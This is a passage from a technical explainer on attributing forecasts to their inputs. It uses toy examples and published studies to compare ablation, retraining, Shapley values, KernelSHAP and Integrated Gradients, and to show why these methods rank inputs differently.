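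In one study, researchers started with wind, temperature and surface pressure, then trained new networks with further groups of inputs. The order in which they added the groups affected how much each one improved the estimates. Adding the moisture variables directly to the starting set greatly improved the estimates of both heat and moisture transport. When they added the same variables after several sets of horizontal gradients, only the moisture transport estimates improved significantly.

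The effect of order was larger still in networks that received inputs only from nearby altitudes. Adding vertical air velocity directly to the starting set raised R², the share of variance explained, by 588% to 906%, while adding it last raised R² by at most 79%. The larger percentages are so high partly because R² started below 0.1.

The retraining experiments suggested that vertical velocity and the horizontal gradients were important. But in the network trained on all the inputs, Shapley values were relatively small for vertical velocity and extremely small for the gradients. Ismaili and colleagues speculate that the network relied on moisture and vertical velocity instead of the gradients that measure whether air is converging or spreading out, since these inputs may carry similar information. This explanation is consistent with the difference between the two methods.

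A retraining score can also reflect how well the training went. Adding temperature gradients improved the estimates of west–east momentum transport by 49%, although in theory the wind profiles may already contain much of that information. Ismaili and colleagues suggest that the theoretical link between wind and temperature may break down at such small scales, or that training may have stopped short of the best solution, so that even redundant inputs helped. If the second explanation is right, part of the 49% reflects the difficulty of training rather than information the wind profiles lacked.

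Even an input with a high score may be worth leaving out. The vertical velocities in the study came from a detailed simulation and may contain traces of the small-scale motion that the network was supposed to estimate. Ismaili and colleagues therefore advise against using vertical velocity when the network runs inside a coarse climate model.

### Change in forecast and change in error

So far the toy scores have measured how far the forecast moves. If the true load turns out to be 1.0, they can also measure whether each input helped:

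| Removed | Forecast | Squared error | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 0.09 | |
| a (load a week ago) | 1.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| b (yesterday's load) | 1.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| c (temperature) | 1.0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| a and b | 0.3 | 0.49 | +0.40 |

Temperature changed the forecast more than any other single input, and it made the forecast worse. Ranking the inputs by how much they helped gives a, b, c, with last week's load first only because it did not make the forecast worse. This order is the reverse of the ranking by change in forecast.

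If the true load had been 1.3, the forecast would have been perfect. Removing temperature would then have raised the squared error by 0.09 and removing yesterday's load would have raised it by 0.04, so the two rankings would have agreed. An error-based score for one forecast depends heavily on the true load that day, so these scores are usually averaged over many forecasts.

There is a simple relationship between the two measures. Let e be the original error, forecast minus truth, and let d be the change in the forecast when the input goes. The squared error then changes by

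(e + d)² − e² = d² + 2ed.

For temperature, e is 0.3 and d is −0.3, so the change is 0.09 − 0.18 = −0.09. The d² term is never negative, but 2ed can be positive or negative. If the model's errors are unrelated to d, the 2ed terms average to zero over many forecasts, and the average increase in squared error equals the average squared change in the forecast.

This is what happens in Hooker and Mentch's linear models, at least on the training data and on average over permutations. It is not guaranteed for neural networks, particularly in a period outside their training data. If a network's forecasts respond too strongly to temperature, they will tend to be too high when temperature raises them and too low when it lowers them. Temperature could then rank first by change in forecast and last by contribution to accuracy.

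### Ablation in a conflict forecaster

In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) use ablation to explain forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. Their model, DynAttn, predicts monthly deaths up to twelve months ahead for 191 countries and for 13,110 grid cells, each roughly 50 km across. They train it separately for each place. The country version has 123 predictors, including past deaths, drought, population and economic activity.

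Each predictor has a gate, and a penalty during training pushes the gates towards zero unless they help. To ablate a predictor, Iacus and colleagues close its gate and run the same network again. Since the predictors are standardised, this has much the same effect as holding the predictor at its average for the whole window. The ablation importance of predictor j is

Δⱼ = (1/|T|) Σ_τ [SE₋ⱼ(τ) − SE(τ)] / SE(τ),

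where T is the set of forecast dates, SE(τ) is the squared error on date τ, and SE₋ⱼ(τ) is the squared error with the gate closed. A score of 0.4 means that closing the gate raises the squared error by 40% on average.

Dividing by each date's own error gives a lot of weight to forecasts that were nearly right. Suppose closing a gate increases the error from 1 death to 3 in one month and from 100 to 120 in another. The squared error rises by 800% in the first month and by 44% in the second, so the score, which is the average of the two, is 4.22, or 422%. Yet the total squared error over the two months rises by only 44%.

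DynAttn's ablations show that several predictors can matter in the same country. For Rwanda, four had scores above 0.4: two measures of how recently state-based violence had occurred, the number of deaths from such violence five months earlier, and the prevalence of stunted growth among children. Iacus and colleagues interpret this as a 40% increase in squared error without these predictors. But they also say they divided the plotted scores by each country's largest score. If the Rwandan figures come from that plot, 0.4 means 40% of Rwanda's largest score, not a 40% increase in error.

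They also measured elasticity, the percentage change in the forecast when a predictor's standardised value increases by 10%. For Rwanda, the forecast responded most to the efficiency of industrial water use, which was not among the four predictors with high ablation scores. Ablation removes a predictor and measures the change in the forecast's error, whereas elasticity changes the predictor slightly and measures the change in the forecast itself. The mismatch cannot show which of these two differences matters more.

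Iacus and colleagues found that recent violence, both local and nearby, consistently helped predict conflict across four regions in Africa and the Middle East. Drought and rainfall mattered about as much as past violence in the Sahel and the Horn of Africa, but less around eastern Congo and in the Middle East. Slow-changing factors such as population and economic activity added little. They stress that these findings concern prediction, not the causes of conflict.

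The regional findings rest mainly on gate size rather than ablation. Gate size is weaker evidence of importance than ablation because larger weights in the next layer can compensate for a small gate. Iacus and colleagues also computed ablation scores only for predictors in the top 10% by gate size, so an important predictor with a small gate would have no score.

### What each kind of ablation costs

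Masking takes one run of the model on the full input and one more for each group. A load forecaster with six variables needs seven runs to score every variable, or 1,009 to score every cell in a week of hourly data. Each run returns all 24 hourly forecasts, whereas IG needs separate gradients for each hour. Permutation usually takes more runs, because a single shuffle can give an unusual result.

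Retraining requires a new model for each group of inputs removed. Six variables need six new models, or 30 if each is trained from five random starting points, plus five of the full model for comparison. Ismaili and colleagues describe the method as robust but computationally demanding. It suits a small number of groups better than a long list of predictors. Removing each of DynAttn's 123 country-level predictors in turn would mean training 23,493 new models across the 191 countries, while closing the gates requires no new training.

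## Shapley values: averaging contributions over all orders

Removing inputs one after another gives scores that add up to the total change, but each input's score depends on its place in the order. Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging each input's score over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule for cooperative games in 1953. For a forecasting model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is usually the forecast.

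### Coalitions and the value function

A coalition is the set of inputs that count as present in one run of the model. A value function v assigns each coalition a number. The marginal contribution of input i to coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value from adding i to S.

The value function can return a forecast or a reduction in error. It also needs a rule for replacing absent inputs, either with values chosen without regard to the remaining inputs (interventional removal) or with values that are plausible alongside those inputs (conditional removal).

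For the toy forecaster, F(a, b, c) = min(1, 0.8a + 3.2b) + 0.3c, let v(S) be the forecast with the inputs in S at today's value of 1 and the others at their baseline of 0:

| Present | Value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| a (load a week ago) | 0.8 |
| b (yesterday's load) | 1.0 |
| c (temperature) | 0.3 |
| a and b | 1.0 |
| a and c | 1.1 |
| b and c | 1.3 |
| a, b and c | 1.3 |

Three inputs can join in six orders. In three of them a joins before b, so a adds 0.8 and b adds the 0.2 that remains below the cap. In the other three b joins first and adds 1.0, which leaves nothing for a. Temperature adds 0.3 whenever it joins. The averages are the Shapley values:

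- a (load a week ago): (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4
- b (yesterday's load): (0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.6
- c (temperature): 0.3

Shapley values therefore rank the inputs b, a, c. IG ranked them b, c, a, and leave-one-out ranked them c, b, a. Last week's load (a) comes second under Shapley values and last under the other two methods, because Shapley values also credit it for the orders in which it is added before yesterday's load.

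### The formula and its axioms

An input's marginal contribution depends on which inputs joined before it but not on the order in which they did so. The average over orders can therefore be written as a sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single input and 1/3 for the remaining pair. For a, this gives 0.8/3 + 0/6 + 0.8/6 + 0/3 = 0.4.

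The last term, in which every other input is present, contains the leave-one-out score. Ablation uses only this score, whereas the Shapley formula gives it a weight of 1/n, which is one thirteenth for a model with 13 inputs.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms. Efficiency is another name for completeness. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that contribute equally to every coalition. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for an input that never contributes. Additivity requires the scores for the sum of two games to equal the sum of their scores.

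These look much like the axioms for IG, yet the two methods disagree because Shapley's axioms apply only to the table of coalition values, while IG also depends on how F behaves between those points. Suppose the capped part were min(1, 2a + 8b). Either load alone could reach the cap, so the two would be interchangeable in the table, and each would have a Shapley value of 0.5. IG would give 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b, because b supplies four fifths of the rise towards the cap.

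Shapley values, IG and leave-one-out give the same scores on a linear model if they use the same baseline. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) derives Shapley values for several classical forecasting models. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of past values. If a past value y has weight β and is replaced by y* when absent, its Shapley value is β(y − y*), because adding y to any coalition changes the prediction by that amount.

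### Estimating the average

For a nonlinear model, calculating Shapley values exactly generally requires the value of all 2ⁿ coalitions. The toy forecaster has 8 coalitions, and a model with 13 inputs has 8,192. One of TempShap's experiments has 336 cells, so the number of coalitions has 102 digits. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample. Many of these estimators belong to the SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) framework.

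The most direct estimator samples orders instead of using them all:

1. Draw a random order of the inputs.
2. Start with every input absent. Fill the gaps with values from a background dataset, such as the training data, and run the model. Do this many times and average the forecasts.
3. Give the first input its actual value and compute the average forecast again. The change is that input's marginal contribution.
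4. Add the other inputs in turn, recording each change.
5. Go through the same order in reverse, then repeat everything with new orders and average each input's contributions.

In the toy forecaster, which uses the baseline of 0 instead of background data, adding the inputs in the order a, b, c gives contributions of 0.8 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.3 for c. The reverse order gives 0 for a, 1.0 for b and 0.3 for c. Averaging these two orders gives the exact Shapley values, because only the two loads, a and b, interact, and reversing the order changes which of them joins first. Larger models usually have more complicated interactions and need more orders.

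Checking completeness can show when IG needs more steps, but it can't show whether a Shapley estimate uses enough orders. The contributions along any single order add up to the total change, so the sum can be correct while the individual scores are far from their averages over all orders.

Google Cloud offers this kind of estimate, called sampled Shapley, in its forecasting service. According to its *Feature attributions for forecasting*, the baseline is the median for numerical inputs and the most common value for categorical ones. Google Cloud warns that attributions could change dramatically with more sampled paths, and that their interpretation might change significantly with a different baseline. It advises users to choose a baseline relevant to their question.

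KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), turns the problem into a regression. It looks for scores that make φ₀ plus the scores of the inputs in S as close as possible to v(S) across many coalitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the weight of a coalition with k of n inputs as

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

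where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula gives an infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the regression has to match those two exactly. Small and large coalitions count most. With 13 inputs, a coalition of one input has a weight of 1/13 and a coalition of six has a weight of 1/6,006.

When all coalitions are included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In the toy forecaster, the six partial coalitions each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is again 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that, for larger models, always includes the empty and full coalitions and samples the others in proportion to their weights.

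The regression uses every run of the model to estimate every input's score, an advantage noted in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024). *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found a penalised version of the regression much more accurate than averaging over sampled orders for two decision trees, one that used 10 inputs and one that used 3 out of 100. Averaging worked well in small or nearly linear models.

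Villani and colleagues report that KernelSHAP cannot be computed for long windows, because some coalition weights are too small for a computer to represent. This limit probably depends on the software, since KernelSHAP has produced explanations in a few minutes for a forecaster with about two thousand input values.

### Groups as players

That forecaster comes from *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, by Hertel, Pütz and colleagues. It predicts a week of German electricity load from 2,184 input values, made up of the previous week's load and six covariates for both weeks. With ten random orders, each used forwards and backwards, and 100 background samples per coalition, one explanation takes 4,368,000 model runs.

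Grouping the inputs reduces the computation. If each of the seven past days of load is one player and each covariate is another, there are 13 players, and the same procedure takes 26,000 runs. In the study's tests, grouping reduced the time per explanation from 484 to 3.5 seconds.

Dividing a series into more players can increase its total share of the credit, even though the model stays the same. Suppose temperature, yesterday's load and last week's load could each produce the whole forecast alone. As three separate players, they would each get a third of the credit, so load would get two thirds in total. If the two loads were grouped as one player, load and temperature would get half each.

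Owen values avoid this by first treating all past load as one player alongside the covariates, then dividing its share among the days. In this example temperature would get a half and each load a quarter. Hertel and Pütz's team used Owen values so that splitting past load into seven days would not affect how it compared with the covariates.

### Forecast error as the payoff

In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) divided an improvement in accuracy, rather than a forecast, among groups of inputs. They asked whether the individual price quotes behind the UK consumer price index help to predict inflation 1 to 24 months ahead. Their model uses boosted decision trees rather than a neural network, but the Shapley calculation is the same for both.

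Chen and colleagues summarised each month's price changes in 11 spending categories, using statistics such as the share of prices that did not change. The trees produced a forecast from these statistics. They then combined this forecast with one from macroeconomic data and another from past inflation alone, giving more weight to forecasts that had recently been more accurate.

They divided the inputs to the trees into five groups, which form 2⁵ = 32 coalitions. The value of a coalition at horizon h is

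v_h(S) = 100 × (MAE_baseline − MAE_S) / MAE_baseline,

where MAE is the mean absolute error. The baseline combines only the macroeconomic and past-inflation forecasts, so the empty coalition has a value of zero. For every other coalition, Chen and colleagues retrained the trees on the groups it contained. They kept the training settings already chosen for the full model, because searching for new settings each time would have multiplied the cost of the search by 32.

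Because each coalition has its own trained model, the scores measure how useful each input's information is to this forecasting procedure, as ablation with retraining does.

The table shows the scores averaged over all 24 horizons, as percentages of the baseline error:

| Group | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prices that did not change | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Mean and middle three deciles of price changes | −0.78 | 0.68 |
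| Top three deciles | −0.20 | 0.77 |
| Bottom three deciles | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Month of the year | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Total | −0.40 | 2.91 |

A negative score here means that adding the group increased the error, on average over the possible coalitions of other groups. Removing that group from the full model may not reduce the error, because a group can increase the error when added to small coalitions but reduce it when added to all the others. When the payoff is the forecast itself, a negative score means only that an input lowered the prediction, which may have made it more accurate.

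Overfitting may explain the negative scores before 2020, when inflation was stable and the price data could add little. Chen and colleagues found that giving the trees more statistics made the forecasts less accurate in both periods, and they consider overfitting the likely cause.

After 2020, the ranking changed with the horizon. The month of the year helped at every horizon, and most at long ones. The top deciles contributed most at short and medium horizons. The bottom deciles were most useful about 11 to 14 months ahead and became harmful at longer horizons. The mean and middle deciles were most useful at the shortest horizons and again from about 20 months. The share of unchanged prices was harmful at short horizons and helpful at the longest, so its average of −0.12 combines two opposite effects.

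The month of the year ranks first, but this result calls for caution. Both baseline forecasts already account for seasons, so the month's score reflects what the calendar adds in combination with the price data. The differences between the groups are also small, since all five together reduced the error by only 2.91%.

### A forecaster trained to work without some inputs

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues built SHAPformer, a forecaster that can run on any subset of its 13 input groups, to avoid inventing values for absent inputs. They described it in a 2025 preprint and published an extended study in 2026.

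SHAPformer is a Transformer, a type of network that combines information from its inputs through a mechanism called attention. Attention computes a score aᵢ for each element of the input and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).

Setting aᵢ to −∞ makes the element's weight exactly zero, so later layers receive nothing from it. SHAPformer uses this to hide whole covariates or whole days of past load.

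The network also has to learn to forecast from incomplete inputs, since otherwise its forecasts could be arbitrary when something is missing. Each covariate and each past day therefore has a 50% chance of being hidden in each training example. If the groups are hidden independently, the network receives all 13 in only about one example in 8,192.

This had little effect on accuracy. On the German load data, SHAPformer's root mean squared error was 265.9 MW, compared with 263.1 MW for a Transformer with the same architecture and ordinary training. On electricity prices, its error was about 8% lower than the ordinary Transformer's. The main drawback was training time, which rose from about 16 minutes to three and a half hours on the load data.

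The team compared its explanations with those of three sampling methods applied to the ordinary Transformer. PermutationSHAP samples orders as described above, and WindowSHAP does the same with groups. The two error columns show errors on artificial data for which the team could calculate reference scores.

| Method | Time, load data | Time, artificial data | Error in importance (percentage points) | Error in local scores |
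|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 137 s | 252 s | 11.1 | 0.063 |
| PermutationSHAP | 484 s | 1,124 s | 8.0 | 0.056 |
| WindowSHAP | 3.5 s | 7.8 s | 5.4 | 0.049 |
| SHAPformer | 0.6 s | 21.9 s | 1.6 | 0.016 |

SHAPformer was about 800 times faster than PermutationSHAP on the load data, but most of the speedup came from grouping. WindowSHAP was 137 times faster than PermutationSHAP, and SHAPformer was about six times faster than WindowSHAP. On the artificial data, SHAPformer was slower than WindowSHAP because the model was larger and a fourteenth group doubled the number of coalitions to 16,384. SHAPformer evaluates every coalition, so its scores are exact for its chosen groups, while the other three methods give estimates.

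The team generated the artificial data, 120,000 two-week load curves, from a known formula with daily, weekly and yearly patterns, holidays and two irrelevant covariates. They computed reference Shapley values for the formula, and SHAPformer's scores were the closest to these. Its scores for the irrelevant covariates were almost zero, though it underestimated the importance of the month of the year.

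The comparison favours SHAPformer in one respect. The reference scores describe the process that generated the data, but the sampling methods explained a different network, an ordinary Transformer, which may have learned to rely on other inputs. The sampling methods' larger errors could therefore come from the Transformer, the sampling, or both. The team acknowledges that an accurate explanation of a model can differ from the reference if the model has learned other patterns.

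SHAPformer's rankings also depended more on the training run. Over five runs on the load data, the standard deviation of a group's importance averaged 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 0.75 for the sampling methods on the ordinary Transformer. Even exact scores for one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to the scores after retraining.

### Leaving inputs out of pretrained models

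Some pretrained forecasters can already run on incomplete inputs. Hertel and colleagues used this ability in their study of Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, the latter built on a model for tables of data. Both can forecast a new series without further training and accept histories of different lengths.

The study used seven groups: the last day of load, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, all earlier load, and the three covariates (holidays, temperature and solar irradiance). The researchers ran each model on all 2⁷ = 128 coalitions. They removed a covariate by leaving it out of the input, and the oldest load by shortening the history. For more recent load, they marked the values as missing in Chronos-2 and deleted the corresponding rows in TabPFN-TS. An explanation took about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS.

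The two models ranked the covariates in the same order, with holidays first and irradiance last. Holidays received 6.5% of the total attribution in TabPFN-TS, more than in Chronos-2. The holiday indicator also marks Sundays, and TabPFN-TS used it to predict lower load on Sundays and higher load on Mondays. Chronos-2 inferred most of the weekly pattern from past load. Load from more than four weeks earlier received 29% of the attribution in TabPFN-TS and 24% in Chronos-2.

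Neither model could supply a value for the empty coalition, because a forecast needs some input. The researchers instead used the average load over roughly the previous year. With seven groups, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/7 in every score, so raising this average by 70 MW would lower all seven scores by 10 MW. The order of the signed scores would stay the same, but the importance ranking could change because it uses absolute values, which would grow for negative scores and shrink for large positive ones.

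## Saturation, redundancy and interaction: why the formulas order inputs differently

The toy forecaster is F(a, b, c) = min(1, 0.8a + 3.2b) + 0.3c, with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and an input of (1, 1, 1). The three methods give these scores:

| Method | a (load a week ago) | b (yesterday's load) | c (temperature) | Sum | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | b, c, a |
| Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | b, a, c |
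| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | c, b, a |

Temperature scores 0.3 in every row, yet it ranks second under IG, third under Shapley values and first under leave-one-out. All three methods rank yesterday's load above last week's. The rankings differ only because each load score is above 0.3 under some methods and below it under others. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 between IG and each of the other two methods, and −0.5 between Shapley values and leave-one-out.

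The amount of disagreement therefore depends on the weight of temperature, even though temperature has nothing to do with the cap:

| Weight of temperature | IG | Shapley values | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | b, a, c | b, a, c | b, c, a |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | b, c, a | b, a, c | c, b, a |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | b, c, a | b, c, a | c, b, a |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | b, c, a | c, b, a | c, b, a |
| Above 0.8 | c, b, a | c, b, a | c, b, a |

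The load scores are the same in every row of this table. When temperature's weight is above 0.8, the three rankings match, although each load's score still differs between methods.

### Where each method evaluates the forecaster

If the three inputs are the axes of a cube, the baseline is at one corner and today's input is at the opposite corner. IG follows the diagonal between them. Shapley values use all eight corners, while leave-one-out uses only today's corner and the three next to it.

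The formulas measure the same thing along different lines. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrite the leave-one-out score as the input's change times its average derivative, just as in IG, except that only one input moves along the line while the others stay at today's values. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, also describe Shapley values in terms of paths. Each order of adding the inputs is a path along the edges of the cube, so n inputs have n! paths, and the Shapley value is the average over all of them.

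In the toy forecaster, the derivative with respect to a load is the load's weight below the cap and zero above it, so a load's score is its weight times the share of the line below the cap.

| Line | Share below the cap for a | Share below the cap for b |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (IG) | 25% | 25% |
| Edge with the other load at its baseline | 100% | 31.25% |
| Edge with the other load at today's value (leave-one-out) | 0% | 6.25% |
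| Average of the two edges (Shapley values) | 50% | 18.75% |

Multiplying the first column by 0.8 and the second by 3.2 gives the scores above.

Last week's load overtakes temperature under Shapley values because they include the edge where yesterday's load stays at its baseline. Last week's load raises the forecast along that whole edge, by 0.8 in total. On the diagonal that Integrated Gradients follows, both loads rise together, so last week's load never rises while yesterday's load stays at its baseline.

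Temperature overtakes yesterday's load under leave-one-out for a different reason. Leave-one-out varies yesterday's load only while last week's load is at today's value. At that value, last week's load already supplies 0.8 of the 1.0 that the cap allows, so yesterday's load can add only 0.2. Yesterday's load adds much more along the diagonal and along the other edge.

The choice of line matters most when the model behaves differently far from the diagonal. Ward and colleagues trained a tree-based classifier on 600 points with two strongly correlated inputs, then retrained it with extra points scattered across the square. They explained predictions for points on the centre line, using the original 600 points as baselines. Without the extra points, Shapley values and a version of IG adapted to decision trees both gave the two inputs nearly equal scores. With 200 extra points, the first input's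 Shapley value was up to six times the second's, while the IG scores changed relatively little.

The extra points had changed the model mainly away from the centre line, in the region the Shapley paths pass through. Ward and colleagues recommend Shapley values when it makes sense to switch inputs fully on or off one at a time, and a straight path when gradual change makes more sense. If neither kind of change has a clear meaning, they prefer the straight path because it usually stays closer to the data.

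Ancona and colleagues argued in 2017 that leave-one-out better explains each input in isolation, while IG better captures the effect of several inputs together. They applied both to a network that recognises handwritten digits, using an image of a zero. IG gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, whereas leave-one-out did not. When they blanked pixels in the order of each ranking, the leave-one-out order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the IG order had the larger effect.

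The toy forecaster supports the first half of this conclusion but not the second. Leave-one-out ranks temperature first, and removing it lowers the forecast by 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the input ranked first by the other methods. Leave-one-out and IG have the same top two inputs, yesterday's load and temperature, and removing both lowers the forecast by 0.5. Shapley values rank the two loads highest, and removing both lowers the forecast by 1.0.

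### When the methods agree

Suppose the inputs fall into groups that do not interact with each other. The forecaster is then a constant plus a separate function of each group:

F(x) = k + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_G(x_G),

where x_g contains all the inputs in group g. With the same baseline x′, all three methods give group g a score of f_g(x_g) − f_g(x′_g). The proof takes one step for each method:

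- **Leave-one-out:** removing group g changes only f_g, so every other term cancels in the difference between the two forecasts.
- **Shapley values:** adding group g to any coalition changes the forecast by f_g(x_g) − f_g(x′_g). The average over all orders is therefore the same amount.
- **IG:** the derivative of F with respect to an input in group g is the derivative of f_g alone. Completeness, applied to f_g, makes the scores in the group sum to f_g(x_g) − f_g(x′_g).

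In the toy forecaster, the two loads form one group and temperature forms the other. All three methods score the load group 1.0 and temperature 0.3, so they all rank load above temperature. Leave-one-out gives this result only when it removes both loads together.

Ward and colleagues prove a stronger result for forecasters in which each group contains a single input. The score f_i(x_i) − f_i(x′_i) is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms including completeness, linearity and symmetry, so every method that satisfies these axioms gives the same ranking.

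Ancona and colleagues compared attribution methods using a property called Sensitivity-n, which a method has if the scores of any n inputs add up to the change in output when those inputs are removed together. Leave-one-out always has it for n = 1, and IG has it when n is the total number of inputs. They proved that no method in their comparison has it for every n, except on linear models, but the proof relies on interactions between inputs. A sum of single-input functions, such as x² + y², has no interactions, so leave-one-out and IG have the property for every n there too.

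They also tested the property on real networks by removing random sets of inputs. The larger the set, the less reliably the leave-one-out scores predicted the change in output. The exception was a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods gave equivalent results on it, which suggests that each word affected its output almost independently of the others.

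Some forecasters are linear by design. DLinear splits a series into a moving average and a remainder, makes a linear forecast from each, and adds the two. Zhao and colleagues used it to check their Shapley estimates because its exact scores follow the simple formula given earlier for linear models. On three real datasets, the correlation between the estimates and the exact scores was 1.00. Those calculations used the forecast as the payoff. When the payoff is squared error, the exact scores no longer follow this formula.

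### How the methods divide an interaction

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The size of an interaction is the effect of adding both inputs minus the sum of the effects of adding each one alone.

For F = xy, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), changing either input alone has no effect, but changing both raises the output from 0 to 1, so the whole change is an interaction. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, x and y both equal α, so the derivative of F with respect to each is α, which averages ½ as α goes from 0 to 1. IG therefore gives each input ½. Shapley values also give each input ½, the average of the 0 it adds when it comes first and the 1 it adds when it comes second. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, because resetting either one to its baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0.

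For F = x²y, the derivatives along the diagonal are 2α² for x and α² for y, which average ⅔ and ⅓. The four corner values are the same as for xy, so the Shapley values and leave-one-out scores do not change.

| Function | IG (x, y) | Shapley values (x, y) | Leave-one-out (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| x²y | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou et al., 2023) derives a general rule that covers these cases. It uses a Taylor series around the baseline to split the model's output into the effects of single inputs and of interactions. IG, Shapley values and leave-one-out all give an input the full effect it has alone. For each interaction, leave-one-out gives the full amount to every input involved, Shapley values divide it equally, and IG divides each term in proportion to each input's exponent.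 The expansion requires a smooth function, so the paper suggests analysing a smooth approximation of ReLU networks.

One example is a model that recognises a study room from the objects in it. Its output is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. When all three are present, the output is 5. Leave-one-out gives the book a score of 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, a total of 9. Shapley values give the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each, a total of 5.

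The cap in the toy forecaster also creates an interaction, but a negative one. Last week's load alone raises the forecast by 0.8 and yesterday's load alone raises it by 1.0. Together they raise it by 1.0 instead of 1.8, so the interaction is −0.8. The three methods differ only in how they subtract it:

| | a (load a week ago) | b (yesterday's load) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
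| Shapley values | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| IG | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

Leave-one-out subtracts the whole overlap from each load's score, so both loads rank below temperature. The same rule raises the scores of inputs that affect the output only in combination. In F = xy + 0.7z, with all inputs at 1 and all baselines at 0, leave-one-out ranks x and y first, with scores of 1 each against 0.7 for z. IG and Shapley values both rank z first, because they also give it 0.7 but give x and y only 0.5 each.

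IG subtracts more from last week's load than from yesterday's because of when the forecast reaches the cap. Alone, last week's load would raise the forecast along its whole path. On the diagonal, where both loads rise together, the forecast reaches the cap after 25% of the path, so last week's load stops contributing there and loses 0.6. Yesterday's load alone would reach the cap after 31.25% of the path, so stopping at 25% means it loses only 3.2 × 0.0625 = 0.2.

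IG and Shapley values agree on some interactions. Ward and colleagues prove that their scores are identical when the model contains only functions of single inputs and products of two inputs, such as xy. Each order of adding the inputs has a reverse order, and the two paths' deviations from IG's diagonal path cancel. The methods also agree on a product of three inputs, such as xyz, because the exponents are equal and each input gets a third. Caps and products containing a squared input can make them disagree.

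*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit on the gap between an input's IG score and the effect of changing that input alone. With inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the gap is at most half the largest absolute value of Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ over all inputs i and all points in the cube. Each term in the sum measures how the response to input i changes as input j changes. For xy, the limit is ½ and so is the gap, because each input scores ½ under IG but has no effect alone. In a real network, the limit could be far above the actual gap, since it depends on the most extreme point in the cube.

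People disagree about whether x should get more credit than y in x²y. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, consider the equal split that Shapley values give unsophisticated when the formula shows that one input plays a larger part. They find it much more equitable to divide credit by exponents, as IG does.

The objection is that the exponents depend on how the developer prepared the data. If the developer squares x before passing it to the model, the model computes uy, where u = x². The forecasts are the same, but IG now gives each input ½. Ward and colleagues point out that transforming an input in this way never changes its Shapley value.

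A wind power forecaster could raise the same problem. Suppose its output is the cube of wind speed times the capacity in operation, with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0. IG gives wind speed ¾ of the credit if the model receives the speed itself, but ½ if it receives the cube. A third input that separately added 0.6 to the output would rank below wind speed in the first case and above it in the second. Anyone comparing IG rankings from two forecasters should therefore check that both used the same input transformations.

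### What happens when one input copies another

Redundancy can distort leave-one-out scores even for a linear forecaster if the payoff is accuracy. Suppose two inputs always have the same value s, the baseline is zero, and the forecaster averages the inputs to give a correct forecast.

| Inputs removed | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | s | 0 |
| One copy | s/2 | s²/4 |
| Both copies | 0 | s² |

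Removing both copies increases the squared error by s², which is the pair's joint value. Leave-one-out gives each copy s²/4, so the two together get only half the joint value. Under Shapley values, the first copy to join reduces the squared error by 3s²/4 and the second by s²/4. Averaging over the two orders gives each copy s²/2, so the pair gets its full joint value.

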